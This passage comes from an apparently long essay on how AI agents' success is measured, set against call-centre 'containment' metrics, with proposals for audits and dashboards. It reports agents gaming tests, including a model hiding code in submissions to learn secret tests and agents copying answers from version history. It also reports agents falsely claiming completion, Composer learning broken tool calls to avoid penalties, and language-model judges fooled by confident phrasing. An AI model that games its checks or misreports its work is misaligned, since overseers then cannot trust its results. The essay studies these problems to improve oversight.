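| Have two people read the runs (estimate from a sample of 120) | 57% |
| Check only whether a change was due and whether one happened | 77% |
| Have a language model read the transcript | 96% |

The judge passed 929 (92.3 percent) of the 1,007 runs that failed the database comparison. When it judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time, so a manager who tested it by repeating its work would have found it almost perfectly reliable.

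The database comparison's pass rate is close to the human readers' partly because its wrong passes and wrong failures offset each other. It wrongly passed 7 percent of all runs and wrongly failed 11 percent. The judge wrongly passed 40 percent and wrongly failed 2 percent.

In one run, the agent cancelled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it to. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The human readers found 11 such forbidden changes in their sample, and the judge passed all of them, even when it was shown the policy.

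Im then tried a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the sample. Without the policy in its prompt, it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the readers considered fully correct. If a company added the policy to its judge's prompt, its reported success rate would fall sharply even though the agent's work had not changed.

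The crude check in the third row caught all 11 forbidden changes. It needs no model, only a note for each kind of request on whether the agent should change anything. But it missed 25 sampled runs in which the agent should have made a change but made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. It would also pass the search for the wrong parcel, because the agent was supposed to open a search and did.

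The two readers were Im and a colleague, so their verdicts are less independent than they could be. They also often disagreed about whether a run complied with the policy. But the gap between 57 and 96 percent is too large for these doubts to explain, and the database comparison found nearly the same gap without using their verdicts.

An agent's tool call may break policy even when the database ends up correct. Im cites a study of tau2-bench's airline tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), who found that this happened in 8 to 17 percent of the tool calls that changed data.

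### METR's three readings of one model

Outside customer service, the best-known measure of what agents can complete is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) also makes this point.

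The estimate depends on what counts as completing a task. For example, a model might attempt ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours, solve three properly, pass four by cheating and fail three. It has then completed three tasks, or seven if the ones it passed by cheating count.

- If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in 3 of 10 tasks, and its horizon is probably below eight hours.
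- If METR discards the runs with cheating, the model succeeds in 3 of 6, which puts the horizon at about eight hours.
- If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds in 7 of 10, and the horizon is probably above eight hours.

For METR, cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software around the model. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR published three estimates:

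| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same model and the same runs. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Values beyond 270 hours are far outside the range its tasks are suited to. Discarding runs leaves no data for several long tasks that would have been informative, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

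The lowest figure may be too low, because the usual rule counts a task as failed whenever the model cheats, even if it might have been able to solve the task properly. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

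Call centres have the same three options for counting callers who give up in the phone menu. METR could compare the results because it had checked the records for cheating. Software that logs only whether the final test passed would produce the highest of the three figures, with no sign of the cheating.

### Passes that came from the answer key

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI models, looked for the same behaviour in other benchmarks. Its paper, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), re-examined 3,810 runs that had passed. Language models read every run, and a second judge challenged the first judge's verdict. A run counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test or used deception, and that this affected its mark or was meant to.

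On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents have to repair or extend real software, violations often came from the project's version history. The history still contained the official solution, and agents looked it up. The figures below give the share of passed tasks with at least one violation:

| Model | Tasks | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
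| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The test runs differed in whether agents could reach the version history or the internet, so the table doesn't rank the models by honesty. The check on the judges was also small. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the judges matched them on all 31. But when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were new, a pass on this benchmark was evidently poor evidence that the agent had solved the problem.

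Violation rates were lower on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations in 13 percent of its passed tasks and the Anthropic models in fewer than 5 percent. The rate depends on both the agent and what it can access during the test.

Repairing a test can also take more than one attempt. In their case studies, Luo and colleagues found that after they blocked the route an agent had used, agents could still reach the same solution another way. They therefore ran new agents on each repaired task and examined the new passes.

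A model's score may fall when it stops cheating. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, but the number passed without a violation rose from 13 to 32. Fable 5 had committed violations in 36 of its passes, compared with 4 for Fable 5.1.

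## How far the call-centre experience applies to AI agents

Containment rates rose for years while call centres counted customers who gave up as successes. The argument for expecting something similar from AI agents has three premises:

1. The measure counts the absence of a visible problem as success.
2. Those who run the system gain from a high count.
3. Those whom the failures harm are poorly placed to report them.

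If all three premises are true, failures can accumulate while the figures improve, although an agent judged by a flawed measure may still do good work. One false premise can be enough to prevent such a build-up. A manager who loses money on every hidden failure will look for a better measure, and customers who can see a failure and have somebody to complain to will report it.

Several writers have drawn the comparison. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* blames poor results from voice AI on an "institutional habit of measuring deflection and calling it success". Kapture's *Reward Hacking* calls assumed resolutions a mostly harmless case of reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits the measure that grades it instead of doing the task. This stretches the term, because a supplier wrote the rule for assumed resolutions and the chatbot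 may never have adapted to it. Kapture sells customer-service software and the kind of auditing it recommends.

*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) uses customer service failures as evidence that companies judge AI agents too narrowly. Its cases include DPD's swearing chatbot and a McDonald's drive-through system that added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. Customers noticed these failures at once, and videos of the McDonald's system went viral. The call-centre experience is more useful for understanding less visible failures.

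### Silence as success

The first premise holds for some measures of AI agents. *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "Autonomy Index":

autonomy = 1 − human interventions / steps

If people intervene 5 times in a 50-step financial audit, the agent scores 90 percent on the index. Like containment, the index subtracts the cases in which a person stepped in. The proposal pairs it with a goal completion rate, for which the task's owner defines success. A company that used both measures would know more than a call centre that tracked only containment.

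An agent can also claim a success that didn't happen. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 tau2-bench runs by models from eight families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't. In another 753, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish, asked whether to go ahead, or handed the customer over. The rest were ambiguous. If a dashboard counted the 616 false claims as completions along with the 8,146 successful runs, 7 percent of its completions would be false.

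Advani also studied AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated email, payment and shopping apps and record a status when they finish. Two of the four agent designs could record only "success", so their status couldn't show whether a task had been completed, whichever model they used. The other two could record a failure, but they still chose "success" in 76 percent of the failed runs where they recorded a status. That percentage may not apply to current models, because the agents used GPT-4o and other old ones.

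A company can make the first premise false by choosing a better measure, which is easy for many agent tasks. It can test code or check whether a payment is in the ledger. But the Postal Service also had data that could have made its containment rate a better measure, and didn't use it. Whether a company uses such a check depends partly on what it gains from the higher figure it can report without one.

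### Who gains from a high count

A company that deploys an agent has the same reason as a call centre to want a high count, since each recorded completion appears to save its staff work. A supplier paid per completion benefits more directly. In *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation*, a guest post on Call Centre Helper, the software company CallMiner argues that paying for outcomes rewards the "aggressive gatekeeper" if the contract defines success as not transferring the call.

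The CallMiner post describes a customer who tried to cancel a subscription through a chatbot. The chatbot acknowledged that the renewal date in its own system looked wrong, then repeated the same explanation until the customer demanded a transfer. CallMiner suspects that the company's choice of measure caused this, but has no evidence from inside the company. It recommends paying for usage, because the client saves money when the bot gives up quickly. However, a supplier paid by the minute earns more from a long, useless conversation, so this shifts the bad incentive to the supplier.

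Companies can also profit from serving people well. *When AI Optimizes the Wrong Thing* (2026), a brief from the consultancy Bain, reports that Booking.com's owner treats customer service as an investment in future revenue. The owner's service costs per reservation fell by about 10 percent in a year, while customer satisfaction rose. If most companies behaved like this, the second premise would be largely false.

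Bain doubts that they do, because the saving is immediate and the loss is hard to trace, as it was at HMRC. It expects companies to use AI to pursue the same targets faster and more consistently, though this is a consultancy's opinion.

### Who can see the failure

The best objection to the whole argument is that users often check an AI agent's work. A programmer who asks for a login page can open it and try to log in. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the coding company Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in this training than in a simulated test, because real users with work to do are "less forgiving".

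Advani's results are consistent with this. In tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks, where only the agent can change the records, the agent falsely claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of its failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check independently whether things work, it did so in 3 percent. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can check, it had 15 false claims, and it differs from the other domains in further ways, so Advani treats the pattern as a hypothesis.

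Users can only report problems they can see, though. A programmer who asks an agent for a login page sees the page, but may not see that it stores passwords insecurely. The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. Kapture describes an illustrative case in which an agent had to set up a new employee's email, payroll and benefits. It completed two of the three tasks but reported all three as done, so the manager who gave it the job had no reason to complain, and the employee started work without health cover.

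Even users who notice a failure may stop using an agent without complaining. Salesforce describes an agent with 92 percent accuracy and 89 percent task completion whose users went back to doing the work by hand. When asked why, they said the agent didn't work for them, not that it was wrong. Salesforce names no company, so the example may be a composite, but it shows how employees can give up on an agent much as callers hang up.

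The premises therefore fit some uses of agents much better than others:

| System | What a simple dashboard counts | Who gains from a high count | Who could notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menu | Calls without a transfer | Call-centre managers | The caller, who may give up |
| Customer-service agent | Conversations without a transfer or error | The company, and a supplier paid per resolution | The customer, perhaps days later |
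| Coding agent with a programmer watching | Edits that the programmer accepts | The supplier, while the programmer wants working code | The programmer, except for hidden faults |
| Agent that processes invoices overnight | Runs without an error | The department that saves the work | A supplier whom the company underpays, but perhaps nobody if it overpays |

The argument is weakest for the coding agent and strongest for the overnight agent, but coding agents may move towards the bottom of the table. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer's users currently react within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect future agents to work in the background for hours, and feedback to become rarer but clearer because the user will judge a complete result.

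### When training uses the measure

A phone menu can't change its own behaviour to suit the containment rate, so managers pursued the rate by redesigning the menu. A closer precedent for a trained agent is the representative whose manager watches average handle time, the average length of a call, because representatives can adapt to the measure themselves. According to a guest post on Call Centre Helper, managers earned bonuses for keeping handle time low, and representatives responded by rushing customers, cutting off complicated calls and avoiding research. The post gives no data for this.

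An AI agent can change in a similar way if developers train it on the signal they count. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with users, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, runs tests and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions on which the model learned to avoid bad scores:

- Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
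- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

The first case resembles a call centre whose figures exclude callers who hang up in the menu. But here the agent learned to produce more of the excluded cases, without a manager having to think of it.

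Cursor also reports that a version of the model trained this way drew 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages than the earlier one. That could mean fewer users were dissatisfied, or more dissatisfied users left without writing. Cursor's second measure, the share of edits that stay in the user's code, rose by 2.28 percent. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence of improvement, although a faulty edit that nobody notices also stays in the code.

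*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) illustrates the danger with the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Wentworth makes the same objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If the raters overlook a kind of mistake, training can favour that mistake over ones they would catch.

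An invented example shows how an agent can improve while its record becomes less trustworthy. Suppose that training removes ten of an agent's visible failures by teaching it to solve four of the tasks and to hide its failure in the other six:

| Result, out of 100 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 70 | 74 |
| Failed without a visible sign | 10 | 16 |
| Failed visibly | 20 | 10 |
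| Recorded success rate | 80% | 90% |
| Share of recorded successes that are false | 12.5% | 17.8% |

Customers are slightly better off because failures fell from 30 to 26, but the developers now see only 10 of those failures, down from 20. They have fewer examples to learn from in the next round, and the dashboard gives them a reason to assign the agent harder work.

### Logs that somebody can read again

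Agents also have the advantage of leaving much more evidence than phone menus do. A finished task may leave a file, a database entry or a changed program, as well as a log of every tool call. A call centre that kept only peg counts couldn't find out later what had happened in a call, but Luo and colleagues could go back to finished benchmark runs and find the cheating.

Checking logs can also take little time. Advani trained simple classifiers to separate false successes from real ones, using the words and tool results in tau2-bench runs. When a classifier flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, a reviewer would read 100 runs and find about 50 of the 70. The best language-model judge caught 13 percent when it flagged the same number of runs. The classifier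 took about a thousandth of a second per run.

These classifiers need examples from the kind of task they will judge. One trained on airline tasks did much worse on retail tasks, and vice versa, though 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind recovered most of the loss. They also rely on patterns that an agent could learn to avoid. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20 to 25 percent of the verdicts flipped, for both the classifiers and the language-model judges.

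An agent's failures should be easier to find than a phone menu's if the company keeps full logs and reads them, but they may be harder to find if it only looks at the success rate.

### Bad service and misconduct

The call-centre failures in the public record were mostly bad service rather than deliberate deception. When a phone menu repeats "delivered" to a customer who has no parcel, nobody is deceiving her on purpose, and the Postal Service published no false call logs. The history is therefore evidence of how well organisations detect failures, but not of how often AI agents cheat, lie or exceed their instructions.

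How alarming weak detection is depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose a company misses 80 percent of its agent's failures. If the agent fails in 1 percent of tasks, 0.8 percent of all tasks are hidden failures, and if it fails in 30 percent, 24 percent are. The company can't tell from weak detection alone which case it is in, so it has to estimate the failure rate from other evidence, such as tests with known answers or audits of real work.

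Detection also works differently when misconduct is deliberate. Phone menus never concealed anything from the auditors who examined them. An agent that hides a failure, as Composer did in a small way with its broken tool calls, could remove the usual signs of it. The call-centre experience may therefore understate how hard detection can become, but it can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Fixing a model after release

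Developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model after its release. This is one reason to hope that a misaligned model, which pursues something other than what its developers intended, needn't do lasting damage. But somebody has to notice the problem first. If an agent makes r wrong completions a day, then

wrong completions before the fix = r × (days to notice + days to fix)

For an agent with 100 wrong completions a day:

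| Days to notice | Days to fix | Wrong completions |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 12,000 |
| 90 | 1 | 9,100 |
| 7 | 30 | 3,700 |

With Cursor's five-hour cycle, a fix could take less than a day, although finding the cause may take longer. In the public services discussed earlier, errors in the count went unnoticed for months or years. If agents' failures go unnoticed for as long, faster retraining will help little. Some harm also lasts after the fix. For example, a company can't take back a customer's data once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

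Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives the classic version of a larger worry. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured over short periods, and machine learning makes it much more powerful, but it works less well for goals that are hard to measure. Christiano's examples contrast reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live well. As the gap between progress on the two kinds of goal widens, police forces could suppress complaints and companies could manipulate their customers while official figures improve.

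Christiano expects people to cope with this "for a while" by recognising bad measures and improving them. After that, he expects the systems to become too complicated for people to tell what has gone wrong, and society to gradually lose control of its direction. A reviewer later wrote beneath the post that it is light on concrete details, as commenters had pointed out.

Call centres supply some of the missing detail about the early stage, and it is discouraging. The Postal Service was still using containment unchanged nineteen years after specialists had described its flaw and a remedy. Recognising a bad measure therefore doesn't guarantee that people will replace it. But the auditors easily understood the problem once they looked, so the example isn't evidence for the later stage, in which nobody can understand such problems.

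Wentworth anticipates the objection that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and that humanity has survived. Wentworth's reply is that past organisations weren't capable of wiping out the species. That may be true, but the argument then depends mainly on how powerful future AI will be rather than on the measure, and call centres provide no evidence about that power.

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees with Wentworth that repeated testing and repair probably wouldn't make a very capable AI safe, but disputes that it is known to be hopeless. Harms points out that other fields have made progress despite hidden problems, and that each test still provides some evidence. A rough estimate in the essay gives sudden jumps in capability a 25 percent chance of ruining the attempt, deception 50 percent and confusion about the goal 70 percent.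 If the three are independent, the chance of success is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = about 11 percent

Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud. A commenter on the essay replies that the fields that make progress have ways around the problem. One is market pressure, which can work if enough consumers can recognise a bad product.

Some of the uses of agents in the table above meet that condition and others don't. Programmers who run an agent's code can put pressure on its maker, and Cursor fixed both of Composer's tricks. Customers can't do this if they don't know that an agent has failed them. Fixing ordinary failures after release is therefore a reasonable plan where users can judge the work, but a weak one where they can't, unless somebody checks it for them.

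### What a dashboard should record

A dashboard for an AI agent should first separate what the company knows from what the agent reported. The USPS Office of Inspector General recommended splitting contained calls into complete and abandoned ones, but many agent tasks fit neither category when they end. They need a class of their own, "unknown". Suppose that an agent attempts 10,000 tasks in a month and its software marks 92 percent of them complete:

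| Class | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Confirmed complete, by the customer or by a record outside the agent's log | 3,000 |
| Unknown, because the agent reported completion and nobody has checked | 6,200 |
| Recorded as failed | 800 |

The success rate could be anything from 30 to 92 percent, even if every confirmation is correct. A manager who sees this range will want to narrow it, but would have no reason to if the report gave only the 92 percent.

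Some tasks classed as unknown will have a visible result later, so the dashboard should set a date for checking them again. Smart Customer Service's *Goodhart's Law Is Eating Your Voice AI Rollout* suggests counting a contact as a success only if the customer doesn't come back within a set number of days and the agent made no critical error, such as an incorrect refund. It also suggests tracking repeat contacts over 7 to 14 days. The date should depend on the task. A company can check a parcel after three days, a new employee's health cover on the first day of work, and a piece of code after its first month in use. Until then, the task should stay in the unknown class.

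Follow-up won't reveal failures that leave no trace, so the company also needs to audit a random sample of tasks marked complete. The sample has to be random because runs that draw complaints or look suspicious aren't typical. A classifier like Advani's helps find more failures to repair, but the share of failures among the runs it flags is far above the overall rate.

An audit of completed tasks can't show whether the agent's work was useful. An agent might correctly write 500 reports that nobody reads. To measure usefulness, the company needs a holdout group. This can also reveal harm that auditors don't check for, such as more complaints to another department, if the effect is large enough to distinguish from chance.

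#### Auditing 200 completed tasks

Suppose that the company draws 200 tasks at random from the 9,200 marked complete, and auditors find that 30 of them are wrong. That is 15 percent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) = about 5 percentage points

So between 10 and 20 percent of recorded completions are probably false. If all 800 recorded failures are real, the true success rate is

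0.92 × 0.85 = 78 percent

and it probably lies between 74 and 83 percent. The estimate also implies about 1,380 hidden failures in the month, compared with 800 visible ones. A team that worked only from the visible failures would miss nearly two-thirds of the problem. If an audit takes 15 minutes per task, the company has learned this for 50 hours of work.

The auditors need a written rule for what counts as wrong. *CRM-Agent-Bench* found that the wrong action was the most common kind of failure in all sixteen of its test runs, well ahead of a wrong reply, so the auditors should check what the agent did before reading what it told the customer. They should separately record whether it broke a rule on the way to a correct result. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of agents for businesses, counting such defects as failures lowered success rates by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points. It also raised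 the average share of cases that people had to review from 53 to 70 percent, so a stricter standard can remove much of the saving expected from the agent.

Two hundred audits are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. If the agent does something seriously wrong in one completed task in 1,000, the sample has an 82 percent chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no example. The company would have to audit about 3,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Random audits are therefore of limited use for catching a misaligned model, whose worst actions may be very rare. To catch those, the company has to search all its logs for specific warning signs, such as an attempt to open files that the task doesn't need.

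#### If the auditors can be misled

The margin of 5 points covers only the luck of the draw and assumes that the auditors recognise every wrong completion. If they catch only a share c of them and raise no false alarms, then

share of completions that are wrong = share the auditors find wrong / c

The same 30 findings can therefore mean very different things:

| Share of wrong completions that the auditors catch | Completions that are really wrong | True success rate |
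|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 78% |
| 75% | 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 30% | 64% |
| 30% | 50% | 46% |

An auditor that misses more failures reports a higher success rate. Im's language-model judge passed 92.3 percent of the runs that failed the database check. If a similar judge audited the 200 tasks, it would catch about 2 of the 30 wrong ones. The company would then estimate its true success rate at 91 percent, with a smaller margin of error, because the formula narrows the margin when the audit finds fewer errors.

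Advani's work helps explain why such judges fail. Advani measured how often a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, where guessing would give 50 percent. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 65 percent on tau2-bench, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges were more likely to accept that the agent had finished when it used confident phrases such as "successfully", regardless of what had happened. People who read only the agent's closing message could make the same mistake.

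A company can test its auditors by adding tasks it knows were done wrong to the ones they review. If the auditors catch 20 out of 40, then c, the share of failures they catch, is about 50 percent, give or take 15 points. The audit's 15 percent failure rate would then imply a true rate between 23 and 43 percent, and sampling error in the audit itself would widen that range. The planted failures should resemble real ones, since auditors who catch a missing refund may still overlook a refund that was forbidden.

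It is safer to use evidence that the agent can't write, such as the bank's record of the refund, the depot's scan of the parcel or a phone call to the customer. Kapture makes this point too, and sells a separate system that checks whether customers come back and what their accounts show. But Kapture also uses that system's findings to retrain its agents. After enough retraining, the agents may learn to pass the checks without solving the customers' problems. Kapture should therefore keep some of the findings out of training and use them only to measure the agents.
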